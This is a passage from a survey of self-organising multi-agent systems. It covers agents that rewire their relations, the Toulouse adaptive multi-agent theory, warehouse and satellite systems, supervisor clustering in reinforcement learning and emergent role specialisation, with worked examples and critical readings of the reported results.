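Kota and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each result, mostly with up to 25 agents. They measured profit, the reward for finishing tasks promptly minus the cost of messages and changed relations. For the upper benchmark, agents could consult a free central directory that always showed which capable agent had the most spare capacity. For the lower benchmark, agents changed their relations randomly, about as often as under the rule. The researchers also adapted an existing method in which an agent seeking a new link sends a token on a random walk to find a partner. One version used the same tokens for all types of relation, and the other used separate tokens for each type.

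The table shows profit as a percentage of the central directory's, in simulations where agents gradually gained or lost services. In the full method, recent interactions count more than old ones, and overloaded agents look for help.

| Tasks | Agents' services | Full method | All interactions weighted equally | Random changes | Tokens, any relation | Tokens by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
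| Dissimilar | Gained | 93.5 | 88.6 | 76.2 | 46.3 | 58.6 |
| Dissimilar | Lost | 88.2 | 77.9 | 72.4 | 42.1 | 50.2 |
| Similar | Gained | 74.7 | 70.0 | 55.7 | 28.6 | 40.4 |
| Similar | Lost | 78.8 | 67.7 | 47.1 | 22.6 | 31.8 |

Across all experiments, the method reached about 80% of the central directory's profit, some 20 percentage points more than random changes and 40 more than the token methods. Random changes were the stronger baseline, since they beat both token methods in all twelve conditions where services changed. The method's advantage over random changes was largest when tasks resembled one another, because the agents could build links around recurring combinations of jobs. The results show that the method makes better changes than chance does, but not how much a team gains by changing its links at all, because none of the comparison teams kept its first network.

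Another test showed why agents should limit their reviews. As R rose towards 0.9, agents that reviewed every partner at every step eventually made a loss, while the profit of those that chose k partners fell only slightly.

All of this happened in simulation, and Kota and colleagues left trials on real computing systems for later. Ye, Zhang and Vasilakos (2017) observe in *A Survey of Self-organisation Mechanisms in Multi-Agent Systems* that researchers in the field had mainly worked on theory and overlooked the constraints of particular physical systems.

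### Removing whatever prevents cooperation

Since 1995, researchers at IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse, have developed a more general approach called adaptive multi-agent systems theory. Its central idea is that a system's function depends on how its agents are connected, so changing the organisation changes the function. Gleizes and Picard, in *Self-Organisation in Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate this with five agents. Three hold the numbers 2, 10 and 100, one adds and one multiplies. If the multiplier takes 2 and 10 and passes the result to the adder, which adds 100, the system produces 120. If the agents holding 10 and 100 change places, it produces 210, although every agent still does the same thing.

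An agent in such a system looks for failures of cooperation in its own surroundings and acts to remove them. It does not look for the right organisation, and has no information about what the whole system is for. In the theory, failures of cooperation are called non-cooperative situations, and there are seven kinds.

| Stage | What cooperation requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | The agent understands every signal without ambiguity | Incomprehension, ambiguity |
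| Deciding | The information is useful for its reasoning | Incompetence, unproductiveness |
| Acting | Its actions are useful to other agents | Conflict, concurrency, uselessness |

Concurrency means that several agents are doing the same work. In one of Gleizes and Picard's examples, a robot modelled on a foraging ant can follow a strong scent trail or head for food that no other robot has found. A robot following the theory goes to the new food, however strong the trail, because others are already dealing with the food the trail leads to.

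*AMAS4Opt* (Kaddoum and Georgé, 2025) describes three ways an agent can repair a failure: it can adjust its own behaviour, reorganise its links, or open up the system, for instance by creating a new agent. The designer has to work out beforehand which failures each type of agent may meet and write a response to each failure. *Making Self-Organising Adaptive Multiagent Systems Work* (Georgé, Edmonds and Glize, 2004) recommends concentrating the design effort on these responses and illustrates the approach with a flood-forecasting system.

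### What the theory claims about the whole system

The theory's main claim is about functional adequacy. *Multi-Agent Optimization for Safety Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) explains that a system is functionally adequate if an outside observer who knows its purpose judges that it does what its designers built it to do. The claim has two forms that are easy to confuse.

Camps, Gleizes and Trouilhet (1998), in *Properties Analysis of a Learning Method for Adaptive Systems*, proposed the thesis that any system whose parts all cooperate with one another is functionally adequate. Gleizes and Picard present a more modest theorem, that for every functionally adequate system in a given environment, some system with cooperative parts performs an equivalent function. A designer can therefore build only cooperative systems without ruling out any useful function. But the theorem doesn't imply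 that a particular set of cooperative agents will arrive at the function the designer wants, and it sets no limit on how long they might take. To conclude that they will arrive at it, the designer has to rely on the 1998 thesis, which IRIT now presents as an established result.

The thesis depends on strong assumptions. Every agent must be cooperative, which excludes rivals in a market. The agents must also recognise every failure that matters from a list the designer wrote. Finally, cooperation must extend to the environment. If the delivery team from the first section receives parcels with the wrong addresses, the couriers can understand and use every message, help one another, and still deliver every parcel to the wrong house. Under the theory, this can count as a failure of cooperation between the team and its customers, but no agent can act on it unless the complaints reach someone in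 the team.

### Robots in corridors and satellites in orbit

Gleizes and Picard describe simulated robots that carry boxes between two rooms through narrow corridors. A robot with a box and a robot coming back for one can block each other. At first, each robot had rules only for getting out of these jams, such as stepping aside or giving way to whichever robot was closer to its goal. The robots kept making the same mistakes, so the researchers gave each one a private memory. When a robot met another going the opposite way, it stored a marker recording the position and its own current goal. Later, when the robot had the same goal again, the marker made it more inclined to move away from that spot.

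When 300 robots shared two corridors, they came to reserve corridors for one direction of travel, although they didn't communicate and their rules didn't refer to corridors. They also adapted when the researchers closed corridors at random. But each robot had to know its exact position, and the parameters were hard to set.

*Dynamic Mission Planning Performances for Agile Earth Observing Satellites* (Marchand, Francesconi and colleagues, 2025) tests a larger application that is closer to practical use. Its system, ATLAS2, decides which satellite photographs which place and when. One type of agent represents satellites, another customers' requests, and a third the opportunities to take a particular image. Criticality measures how badly a request needs help, and it is high for requests that are hard to fit in. The opportunity agents negotiate over conflicting slots.

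The test had twelve scenarios, ranging from 2 satellites with 3,000 requests to 10 satellites with 12,000. It compared ATLAS2 with a planner that handled one satellite at a time and never revised a decision. ATLAS2 produced better plans in nearly all scenarios, and scored 40% higher in complex scenarios of the smallest class. It took two to three times as long to make its first plan, but could then fit in ten urgent requests in under a minute, whereas the other planner had to start again. The test doesn't show whether negotiation among agents is better than a central planner that can revise its decisions.

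It is also doubtful whether ATLAS2 reorganises itself, because only its plan changes. The three types of agent and the ways they deal with each other stay the same. Similarly, when a dispatcher gives a parcel to a different courier, the delivery team's schedule changes but its organisation doesn't. The robots' one-way corridors are a better example of reorganisation, because they last and affect every later trip.

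### A warehouse network that depends on experience

Niu and Gürdür Broo (2026), in *MORPH*, tested a system with a longer memory in a simulated warehouse, where vehicles carry shelves and a second type of robot, the picker, helps them load. Each robot i has a preference W for each other robot j, between 0 and 1, which starts at zero. The probability that j responds to a request from i is 0.25 + 0.75W. At every step, the preference changes by the rule

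W ← 0.98 W + 0.18 × J × r × A

where J is the overlap between the two robots' current tasks, r is the reward for that step, and A is 1 if they have a link and 0 if not. Preferences therefore grow when two robots share work and deliveries succeed, and otherwise fade by 2% per step. Further rules add a link when two robots' task histories are closely enough related, remove links that have stayed weak, and make it easier to add links when deliveries fall below their usual rate. That last signal comes from the whole warehouse, so the rules aren't entirely local.

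With MORPH, 24 robots made 107.4 deliveries on average using 21% of the possible links, compared with 98.0 when every robot was linked to every other. A much simpler rule that linked nearby robots did better, averaging 113.2, although the researchers had tuned its radius to give it about as many links as MORPH.

MORPH's advantage appeared when demand moved back and forth between the two sides of the warehouse. In a test with 18 robots and six phases, deliveries fell by 7.4% between the third phase and the sixth under MORPH, and by 25.4% under the proximity rule. Niu and Gürdür Broo also ran a version of MORPH that erased all preferences at the start of each phase. It did slightly better than the full system in the third and fourth phases, but by the sixth it made 40.8 deliveries, compared with 44.0 for the full system. Both versions used the same rules, so the difference came from the preferences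 the robots had retained.

Most of the links were too brief to count as organisation. In one run, robots formed and dissolved links 772 times, and only six of these links lasted 400 steps or more. The rest had a median lifetime of 21 steps.

MORPH comes close to learning. Its designers call it training-free because the robots need no practice before they start work, but the robots do improve with experience, and the reward determines which preferences grow. Kota and colleagues' agents record their interactions but value each relation with a formula the designers wrote, so they are further from learning. The researchers tried Q-learning, which would have let the agents estimate this value from reward, but it failed. It needed a separate learner for every pair of agents, and the agents could not tell from the reward which interactions had caused good results.

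This complicates the first section's test for learning, which was to freeze every agent's policy and see whether the pattern still forms. The policy of Kota and colleagues' agents includes the rule for changing links, so the network would still change even if one froze the policy on the first day. A changing network is therefore not in itself evidence that agents have learned how to organise.

### Whether the network is only the algorithm's output

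One can object that none of these systems departs from its design. The designer wrote an algorithm, distributed it over several agents, and got the kind of result it was meant to produce. Similarly, the output of a sorting program is exactly what the programmer specified, even though nobody wrote out the sorted list beforehand.

The usual reply is that nobody could have written the network in advance, and Abbas and colleagues hold that the global behaviour of an emergent organisation can be neither specified beforehand nor predicted. This is plausible for individual links but too sweeping as a general claim. Twenty-four robots have 276 possible links and so about 10⁸³ possible networks, and the best one depends on orders that have not yet arrived. But not knowing the orders need not prevent a designer from specifying the result, just as a programmer can specify alphabetical order without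 knowing which names will be sorted. Some results can also be predicted. The five arithmetic agents can produce only six results if they use each number once, and a designer could list them all. Likewise, anyone who knows that vehicles and pickers cooperate on every delivery could predict that MORPH's strongest preferences would connect vehicles with pickers.

A better reply is that these rules, unlike an instruction to sort a list, don't fully determine the result. Kota and colleagues specified what makes a relation valuable, but each pair of agents judges this from its own history, and agents review partners at random, so the same rule can lead to different networks. In MORPH, the designers even set a target that each robot should link to 35% of the others. This target only influences how easily links form, and the actual figure ranged from 97% with eight robots to 21% with 24.

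Gleizes and Picard propose a stricter test: a function is emergent only if the program does not depend at all on knowledge of that function. The one-way corridors pass this test, but the profits of Kota and colleagues' organisation do not, because the formula for valuing a relation contains the same costs as the formula for profit. Even systems built on the Toulouse theory may have difficulty passing. *Multi-Agent Optimization for Safety Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* points out that the designer must choose how to measure criticality for each problem. The designer will presumably make that choice with the system's purpose in mind.

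| System | What the designer specified | What the agents settled | Degree of departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kota and colleagues' organisation | Kinds of relation, a ban on circular authority, and how to value a relation | Which agents are peers, superiors or subordinates | Third |
| Box-carrying robots | How to avoid and remember oncoming robots | Which corridor carries traffic in which direction | Fourth |
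| ATLAS2 | Types of agent, and measures of cost and criticality | Which satellite takes which image | None, if the plan is the team's work rather than its organisation |
| MORPH | How links form, strengthen and disappear | Which robots prefer to work together | Third |

The objection is strongest where the designer has defined the kinds of link agents can form. Kota and colleagues' agents can arrange their relations in a huge number of ways, but they cannot invent a new kind of relation. The researchers suggest one that might be useful, in which a manager can also see how busy its subordinates are, but a programmer would have to add it.

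## Reinforcement learners that regroup while they learn

Kota and colleagues' agents rearranged their links using a formula that did not change with experience. When agents also learn how to do their work, learning and structure depend on each other. An agent's neighbours largely determine which choices it has, so a new link changes what it has to learn. What it has already learned is also good evidence of which links are worth having.

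*Learning Organizational Roles in a Heterogeneous Multi-agent System* (Nagendra Prasad, Lesser and Lander, 1995) describes L-TEAM, an early system of seven agents that designed steam condensers. The system kept the links fixed and let the agents learn only their roles. Each agent handled one part of the work, such as the pump or the motor, and posted its results to a shared memory. Four of the agents learned when to start a new design and when to extend an existing one. They distinguished eight situations using three yes-or-no questions, such as whether any agent had recently received a new constraint. The researchers call this supervised rather than reinforcement learning, because the agents updated their estimates only from the final outcome of each attempt.

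L-TEAM trained on 150 problems and designed condensers for 100 new ones. Its designs cost 5587.6 on average, compared with 5770.6 for an earlier system with hand-coded roles. A version in which each agent learned a single role for all situations averaged 5616.2, with the pump agent starting every design, so most of the saving came from settling which agent should start. L-TEAM reached only the first degree of departure, since the agents redistributed roles that the designer had already defined. No agent gained or lost a neighbour, so the agents always chose from the same options.

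### Why a new link changes what an agent must learn

Most later work in this line uses a simple problem of sharing out jobs. Each agent receives jobs from outside or from its neighbours, and either queues each job itself or forwards it to a neighbour. Forwarding to each neighbour is a separate action. If the agent also observes how busy its neighbours are, each neighbour adds to the number of situations it has to distinguish.

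If each neighbour is either busy or free, an agent with three neighbours faces 8 situations and has 4 actions, so it must learn 32 values. A fourth neighbour raises this to 16 situations and 5 actions, or 80 values. The agent has no experience of the new neighbour, and its old estimates don't take that neighbour into account.

Zhang, Lesser and Abdallah (2009), in *Self-Organization for Coordinating Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, point out that each learner is affected by other learners, whose behaviour keeps changing. The standard proof that reinforcement learning finds the best policy assumes that what is likely to happen next depends only on an agent's own state and action, which is false when the result also depends on what other agents are doing. The agents may still learn well in practice, for instance if those that depend closely on one another rarely update their policies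 at the same time. But they may also learn slowly, settle on a poor arrangement or never settle. Changing the links between agents during learning adds another source of instability.

### Carrying experience over to a new network

In 2007, Abdallah and Lesser let agents add and drop neighbours while they were learning to share out jobs. Earlier methods had assumed either that the network was fixed or that the agents did not learn. The new mechanism had three steps:

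1. When an agent received a job from a neighbour, it occasionally recommended another agent to that neighbour, namely the one to which it forwarded most of its own jobs.
2. The neighbour added the recommended agent with a certain probability, which depended on how many neighbours it already had.
3. The agent that made the recommendation sometimes dropped the neighbour it used least.

If A sends jobs to B, and B passes most of them on to C, A eventually gets a direct link to C. Kota and colleagues' agents could also bypass a go-between, but they did so by calculating the value of a relation. Here, the recommendation to link A with C comes from B's learned policy.

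Abdallah and Lesser wanted agents with many neighbours to be more likely to drop one. However, the formula they printed makes this less likely as an agent's list of neighbours grows beyond a minimum length, so their proof that the lists stay short doesn't hold as printed.

Each agent kept two tables, one storing the reward it expected from each action in each situation and the other storing the probability of choosing that action. When A added C, it copied B's expected rewards to C and split B's probability evenly between the two. If A had been sending 60% of its jobs to B, it would now send 30% to each and adjust these shares with experience. When an agent dropped a neighbour, it deleted that neighbour's entries and merged the situations that had differed only in how busy the neighbour was, giving more weight to situations it had met more often.

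The test used a grid of 100 agents, with ten runs in each condition. Of the changing networks, the table shows the one that changed fastest.

| Where jobs arrived | Network | Average service time | Times an average job was forwarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Fixed | 45.0 | 4.86 |
| Centre | Changing | 38.7 | 3.00 |
| Boundary | Fixed | 50.4 | 3.91 |
| Boundary | Changing | 45.3 | 2.88 |

The agents learned in both conditions, so the improvement came from the new links. The changing network also helped the agents learn faster, because those far from the incoming jobs received work and gained experience sooner. A simpler version only replaced one neighbour with another and left both tables unchanged. It settled faster but had slightly longer service times in the end.

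In both versions, the agents learned where to send jobs, and a fixed rule turned this knowledge into links. Abdallah and Lesser suggested that a second, slower learner could eventually replace the rule.

### Supervisors that guide the learners

In the 2010 conference version of their paper, Zhang, Lesser and Abdallah left the job network unchanged and placed a layer of supervisors above it. Each supervisor oversaw a cluster of agents and influenced what they tried while learning. The agents formed these clusters themselves, whereas an earlier version of the method had needed a person to define them.

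The workers shared out jobs for 500 time units without contacting their supervisors. Each worker then reported its average workload. Each supervisor worked out the average for its cluster, exchanged this figure with the supervisors of neighbouring clusters, and sent instructions back to its workers. These took two forms:

- A rule forbade certain actions in certain situations. For example, a worker whose workload was above the cluster's average could not add another job to its own queue.
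- A suggestion encouraged or discouraged an action by a degree d between −1 and 1. For example, it might encourage a worker to forward more jobs to a less busy cluster.

Each worker combined these instructions with the policy π that it had learned for itself:

- π′ = 0 if a rule forbids the action
- π′ = π + (1 − π) × η × d if d is positive
- π′ = π + π × η × d if d is zero or negative

Here, π is the learned probability of an action, π′ is the adjusted probability, and η is the worker's receptivity to suggestions in that situation. If π is 0.4, η is 1 and d is 0.5, the probability rises to 0.7. If d is −0.5, it falls to 0.2. In the test, η was 1000 / (1000 + visits), where "visits" counts the times the worker had been in that situation. After 1,000 visits, η is 0.5 and the positive suggestion raises the probability only to 0.55. Experienced workers therefore relied less on suggestions, but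 they still had to follow the rules.

### How strongly one agent affects another

A supervisor in charge of everyone would need too much communication and computation. Zhang and colleagues instead wanted to group agents that strongly affect one another, so that the interactions between clusters would be weak. They measured the effect of a set of agents X on an agent j by the gain of interactions:

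g(X, j) = Σ p(e) Σ p(s | e) V(s)

The first sum covers every event e in which the agents in X affect what happens to j, such as by forwarding it a job. Event e has probability p(e), and p(s | e) is the probability that j is in state s afterwards. V(s) is the reward j can expect in that state under its current policy. The gain therefore depends on both how often X affects j and how much reward j can then expect.

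In the job-sharing test, the reward was minus the expected service time, so every gain was negative. Suppose that 30% of the jobs reaching j come from k, and that these jobs find j lightly loaded half the time (expected service time 12) and overloaded the other half (expected service time 40). Then

g(k, j) = 0.3 × (0.5 × −12 + 0.5 × −40) = −7.8

If another neighbour supplies 10% of j's jobs and always finds j lightly loaded, its gain is only −1.2, so it is more important to coordinate k and j.

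Zhang and colleagues justify the measure by relating it to the team's average reward. If no two agents ever affect a third at the same moment, the gains of all pairs, weighted by the importance of each agent's reward, add up to that average. This condition holds in network routing, for example, where each decision concerns a single packet from a single sender. The clustering method doesn't require the condition.

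The utility of a cluster C is the sum of the absolute gains between its members, in both directions:

U(C) = Σ |g(i, j)|, for all i and j in C with i ≠ j

It uses absolute values because a large negative gain may indicate a pair that needs better coordination, while a large positive gain indicates a pair whose successful coordination is worth preserving. A high total therefore means only that the strong interactions fall inside clusters, where a supervisor can deal with them, and not that the team is performing well.

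In *Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication*, Zhang and Lesser (2013), two of the measure's designers, later acknowledged a weakness in it. A pair of agents may matter a great deal to performance but already be coordinated as well as possible. Putting both under one supervisor then brings no benefit, but the measure still counts in favour of doing so.

### How supervisors trade agents

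At the start, every agent is its own supervisor. Clusters then grow and change through negotiation between neighbouring supervisors, any of which can be both a buyer and a seller. A round has three steps:

1. Each seller advertises how much utility its cluster would lose by giving up each possible set of agents on its border with the buyer.
2. Each buyer calculates how much its own cluster would gain from each set and subtracts the seller's loss. It bids for the set with the largest positive result.
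3. Each seller accepts the bid that brings the greatest net benefit to the two clusters together.

For example, five agents could form two clusters, {a, b, c} and {d, e}, with a maximum cluster size of three. A pair's strength is the sum of its absolute gains in both directions.

| Pair | ab | ac | bc | cd | ce | de |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The utility of {a, b, c} is 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 and that of {d, e} is 4, so the total is 12. If the seller gives up c, it loses the pairs ac and bc, worth 2. The buyer gains cd and ce, worth 7. The net benefit is 5, so the transfer goes ahead. The clusters are now {a, b} and {c, d, e}, with utilities of 6 and 11 and a total of 17. No further transfer would help. Moving c back would lower the total by 5, and {c, d, e} has no room for a or b.

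Each transfer raises the total because supervisors agree only to transfers with a positive net benefit, and a transfer doesn't affect the utility of any third cluster. The agents can be divided in only finitely many ways, so the process must stop. It ends at a local optimum, which may not be the best grouping overall. Suppose each cluster can hold at most two agents, the clusters are {a, b} and {c, d}, and the strengths are ab 1, cd 1, ac 5 and bd 5. Exchanging b for c would raise the total from 2 to 10, but both clusters are full and the protocol allows only one-way transfers. A team might get stuck like this if ab and cd had been the strong pairs at an earlier stage of learning.

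The proof also assumes that the strengths stay the same during the negotiation. As the agents learn, they send jobs to different neighbours, which changes the gains. The supervisors therefore re-estimate the gains and negotiate again in each period. The utility rises during a negotiation but may fall between periods.

### A test with 324 agents

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on an 18-by-18 grid of agents. Jobs took an average of 10 time units to carry out, so the 324 agents could complete at most 32.4 jobs per time unit. Under side load, jobs arrived at a block of nine agents in the middle of each side, at a total rate of 28.8 per time unit. Under corner load, they arrived at an 8-by-8 block in one corner at a rate of 28.6. Both patterns required nearly 90% of the team's capacity, but corner load was harder because all the jobs had to spread from one place.

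The researchers ran each condition ten times. The fixed clusters were square blocks of 9 or 36 agents. Service time includes forwarding, waiting and carrying out the job.

| Load | Organisation | Average service time | Time to converge | Messages per job | Average cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | No supervisors | 33.47 ± 1.67 | 13,000 | 5.81 | None |
| Side | Fixed, small | 29.09 ± 1.27 | 10,000 | 6.04 | 9 |
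| Side | Fixed, large | 29.30 ± 1.46 | 8,500 | 6.16 | 36 |
| Side | Evolving | 28.98 ± 1.15 | 6,500 | 6.59 | 14.50 |
| Corner | No supervisors | Did not converge | | | None |
| Corner | Fixed, small | Did not converge | | | 9 |
| Corner | Fixed, large | 44.94 ± 2.10 | 12,500 | 11.26 | 36 |
| Corner | Evolving | 42.87 ± 2.06 | 10,500 | 11.41 | 25.33 |

Under side load, supervisors clearly shortened service times, but fixed and evolving clusters showed no measurable difference. The averages for small fixed, large fixed and evolving clusters lie within 0.32 of one another, well inside the reported spread. The evolving organisation learned faster, converging 2,000 time units before the large fixed clusters and 3,500 before the small ones, although the paper gives no spread for these times.

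Under corner load, the agents without supervisors did not find the idle agents fast enough, and jobs circulated within the crowded corner. Small fixed clusters didn't solve this. Some overloaded clusters bordered even busier ones, so their supervisors judged their own clusters lightly loaded and gave harmful instructions. The average service time was 2.07 lower with the evolving organisation than with the large fixed clusters, but this difference is about the size of the reported spread.

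Zhang and colleagues conclude that evolving organisations improve both the likelihood and the quality of convergence compared with predefined ones. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the evolving organisation learned faster and avoided the failure of the small clusters. It may have done so partly by finding a better cluster size, since its average cluster sizes of 14.5 and 25.3 lie between the two fixed sizes. A test with fixed blocks of 16 or 25 agents could have separated the effect of size from that of grouping the right agents.

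### What the agents learned and what the designers supplied

The agents had a good deal of freedom over who belonged with whom, but little over the form of the organisation.

| Part of the organisation | How it came about |
|---|---|
| Number of levels | The designers chose two |
| Which agents share a supervisor | Supervisors negotiated over gains estimated from the agents' behaviour |
| Number and size of clusters | The negotiation settled these, up to the designers' maximum size |
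| Who supervises a cluster | A fixed rule picked the member with the lowest communication costs |
| What supervisors can order | The designers wrote the rules for balancing workloads |

The system is at the third degree of departure because the agents built a new organisation out of parts the designers had defined. Zhang and colleagues mention that the same method could add further levels, but the agents could not decide to add them, and they could not abolish the supervisors.

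Workers learned where to send jobs, and a fixed procedure grouped them according to the resulting traffic, so learning shaped the groups only indirectly. If the researchers had frozen every worker's policy at the start, the supervisors would still have formed clusters, but the clusters would have reflected the initial policies.

### Whether to regroup during learning or afterwards

A designer could avoid much of the instability by letting the agents learn first and regroup later. Zhang and Lesser tested this in 2013 with simulated sensors that had to scan the same place at the same time to track a target. In their example, four sensors stand in a row with a target between each neighbouring pair. The middle target is worth 60 and each outer one 40, but tracking the middle target occupies both middle sensors, so neither outer target can be tracked. Sensors that learn independently may settle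 on the middle target, although tracking the two outer ones would earn 80.

Each agent in this method learns which others to consult in each situation. It estimates how much reward it could lose by ignoring a set of agents, and ignores the largest set whose possible loss stays below a threshold. For example, suppose a sensor expects a reward of 100 if it consults everyone, 98 if it ignores sensor A and 70 if it ignores sensor B. With a threshold of 5%, it can ignore A but must consult B. A threshold of 0% makes it consult every agent that affects it, and a threshold of 100% makes it act alone.

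The researchers compared two groups of agents over the same number of learning cycles. One group learned its policies and contacts at the same time. The other learned while consulting every other agent, and only then reduced its contacts. In a network of 20 sensors, the first group earned over 30% more reward. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, it also used over 80% fewer messages to coordinate its actions.

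This is fairly direct evidence that learning and structure should develop together, but the comparison was unfair to the alternative. The agents in that condition had learned policies that relied on consulting everyone, and then had to use them with fewer contacts and no further learning. A fairer comparison would let them learn again once they had settled on their new contacts.

In the same experiment, performance sometimes dropped during learning at thresholds of 5% and 10%. Zhang and Lesser attribute these drops to changes in the agents' contacts, which altered the conditions each agent had learned to deal with. Performance recovered as the agents adapted, but the cycle could repeat. The threshold did not reliably limit losses. In one 15-sensor network, a threshold of 5% reduced performance by about 20%.

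### Grouping agents that behave alike

Some newer systems group agents by similarity. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Mobility Resource Allocation with Hierarchical Adaptive Grouping*, Nooshi and He (2025) simulated agents that move shared bicycles between 106 areas of Manhattan. Agents in the same local group use the same small neural network to choose actions, so they can learn from one another's experience. The system compares the agents' recent states, actions and rewards, then splits groups whose members have become too different and merges groups that have become alike. When a group splits, both halves inherit its network, much as Abdallah and Lesser's agents initialised a new neighbour's values with those of an old one.

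The system met 77.21% of requests for bicycles, compared with 51.18% when every agent learned separately and 43.84% when all of them shared one policy. A version with fixed group sizes reached 75.10%, so most of the improvement didn't require changing groups. Nooshi and He give a single figure for each method and no measure of spread, so the remaining 2.11 points could be due to chance.

*HYGMA* (Liu and Li, 2025) also groups agents by their histories, but uses the groups to decide which agents share observations. The designer sets a minimum and maximum number of groups, and the system picks the number that separates the agents most clearly. During training, it regroups the agents only if the share that would change groups exceeds a threshold. With ten agents and a threshold of 20%, at least three would have to move. Liu and Li prove that the groups eventually settle, and that a higher threshold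 lowers the upper bound on the expected number of regroupings. However, the regroupings that do occur are large, and Zhang and Lesser's results suggest that large regroupings could disrupt learning.

Training in HYGMA also rewards agents for processing information similarly to members of their own group and differently from other groups. An early grouping could therefore reinforce itself, even if another would have suited the task better.

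Similarity is also a different criterion from the gain of interactions, which Zhang and colleagues used. In the delivery team, two couriers on opposite sides of town may have almost identical days and never affect each other, while a dispatcher and a courier behave very differently but depend on each other all day. Grouping by similarity suits agents that share a policy, but the gain of interactions is better for deciding which agents need a common supervisor.

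### Learning the links themselves

In all these systems, a fixed procedure converts what the agents have learned or done into a structure. *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* (2021) made the structure itself something to learn. It added an imaginary coordinator whose only action was to choose a graph G of which agents coordinate with each other. The joint action of n agents then became

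(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, G)

Q-learning estimated the value of each graph as it did for any other action. Reward therefore determined the links directly, without a formula such as the gain of interactions. But one coordinator chose the graph for all the agents, from a class that the designers had fixed.

*Agent Q-Mix* (2026) divides this choice among language-model agents. Each agent selects its own communication action, and these selections together form the graph. The difficulty is rewarding each agent for its part in a collective result. The paper builds on methods that combine the agents' individual values into a value for the whole team. One of these, QMIX, ensures that the team's value never falls when an agent's individual value rises, so each agent can choose the action it values most without comparing every possible combination of the team's actions.

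*Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) applies a similar method over several rounds of discussion. The agents' choices in one round determine the links in the next, and the team receives its reward at the end. The language model stays frozen, so only the network that chooses the links learns. This removes part of the mutual dependence, because the model that writes the answers cannot adapt to its new contacts through training.

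Other recent systems keep groups but let them influence what the agents learn or whom they contact. In *Interference-Aware K-Step Reachable Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agents that can reach the most teammates within a set number of steps become leaders. Each remaining agent joins the smallest group whose leader is within reach. Each group learns its own estimate of how good its joint actions are, so when an agent changes groups, its experience helps improve a different estimate.

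*SCoUT* (2026) tested groups on a larger scale, with up to 100 agents on each side of a simulated battle. Groups usually consisted of agents near one another, and agents favoured their own group when sending messages. With 100 agents in ten groups, about 41% of messages stayed within a group, compared with roughly 10% expected if the groups were equal in size and agents chose recipients at random. Most messages still crossed group boundaries, so a chart of the groups alone would miss them.

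## Roles that appear when agents are trained together

In most of the systems described so far, designers wrote a procedure for turning what agents had learned into groups and links. Agents that train on a shared reward can also divide up the work without such a procedure or any named roles. This requires that the reward be higher when the agents do different things, and that the agents differ slightly in some way that learning can enlarge.

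### How a small difference grows into a role

Suppose that every morning, couriers D and E each choose whether to deliver parcels in the north or the south of town. The team earns 1 if they cover both sides and 0 if they choose the same side.

| | E goes north | E goes south |
|---|---|---|
| D goes north | 0 | 1 |
| D goes south | 1 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that D goes north and q the probability that E does. The team's expected reward is

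J = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Each courier adjusts its own probability in whichever direction raises J. The slope of J is 1 − 2q for D and 1 − 2p for E. If E goes north less than half the time, D raises J by going north more often, which gives E more reason to go south.

At p = q = 0.5 both slopes are zero, but the balance is unstable. If p is 0.51 and q is 0.49, D's slope is 0.02 and E's is −0.02, so p rises and q falls. With a step size of 0.1, the gap between them grows by 20% per step. After 22 steps, D always goes north and E always goes south.

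The table stays the same if the couriers swap names, so starting from p = 0.49 and q = 0.51 leads to the opposite assignment. Whichever courier is slightly more inclined to go north at first ends up there. The initial difference may come from the random initial weights of their networks or from a few lucky mornings. Five couriers with five districts would have 120 equally good assignments, so a designer can't predict from one training run which courier will take which district in the next.

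Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) studied this table, which they called the XOR game, in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that agents with separate policies can learn an optimal assignment by following such slopes, and noted that the result can depend heavily on the initial policies.

### What happens when agents share a network

Designers often train a single network and give every agent a copy, so that each agent's experience improves the policy they all share. In the courier example, sharing a network rules out specialisation because D and E have the same probability α of going north. The expected reward is then 2α(1 − α), which is at most 0.5.

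Methods such as QMIX have a different problem with this table. Each agent ranks its own actions without considering what the others choose, but D should prefer the north only if E goes south, so no pair of individual rankings can reproduce the payoffs. Fu and colleagues prove this for this whole family of methods, whether or not the agents share a network.

A shared network can still produce different behaviour if the agents give it different inputs, so designers often add an identifying number to each agent's observations. According to *HyperMARL* (2024), this practice worsens gradient interference, in which an update based on one agent's experience disrupts what another has learned. HyperMARL uses a second network to generate separate weights for each agent, which made updates less erratic and helped agents specialise.

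*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models that played Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. The agents specialised when each had its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the model, but not when they all shared one. They also had to choose from a fixed menu of options, because the roles collapsed when they could write any map coordinates.

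Separate networks can become unnecessary when agents sense more of their surroundings. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) let simulated agents with identical networks sense more and more of their surroundings, including one another. The advantage of separate networks disappeared because agents in different positions could then act differently under the same policy.

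### Rewards that favour specialists

Amir and colleagues also worked out which rewards make specialists worth having. Each agent divides one unit of effort among M tasks, and the team's reward is

R = U(T(efforts on task 1), …, T(efforts on task M))

The inner function T turns the agents' efforts on one task into a score, and the outer function U combines the scores. The heterogeneity gain is

ΔR = R(het) − R(hom)

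where R(het) is the best reward possible when agents may divide their effort differently, and R(hom) is the best when they must all divide it in the same way.

Whether there is a gain depends on how T and U respond to inequality. A Schur-convex function rises when the same total is spread less equally, and a Schur-concave function rises when it is spread more equally. Specialists benefit from a Schur-convex T because one agent's full effort scores higher than two half-efforts. They also benefit from a Schur-concave U because doing every task reasonably well scores higher than doing one perfectly. The table applies this to two couriers who can split their day between two districts.

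| Score for a district (T) | Reward for the team (U) | Best if both act alike | Best if they may differ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of the busier courier | Score of the worse district | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average effort | Score of the worse district | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
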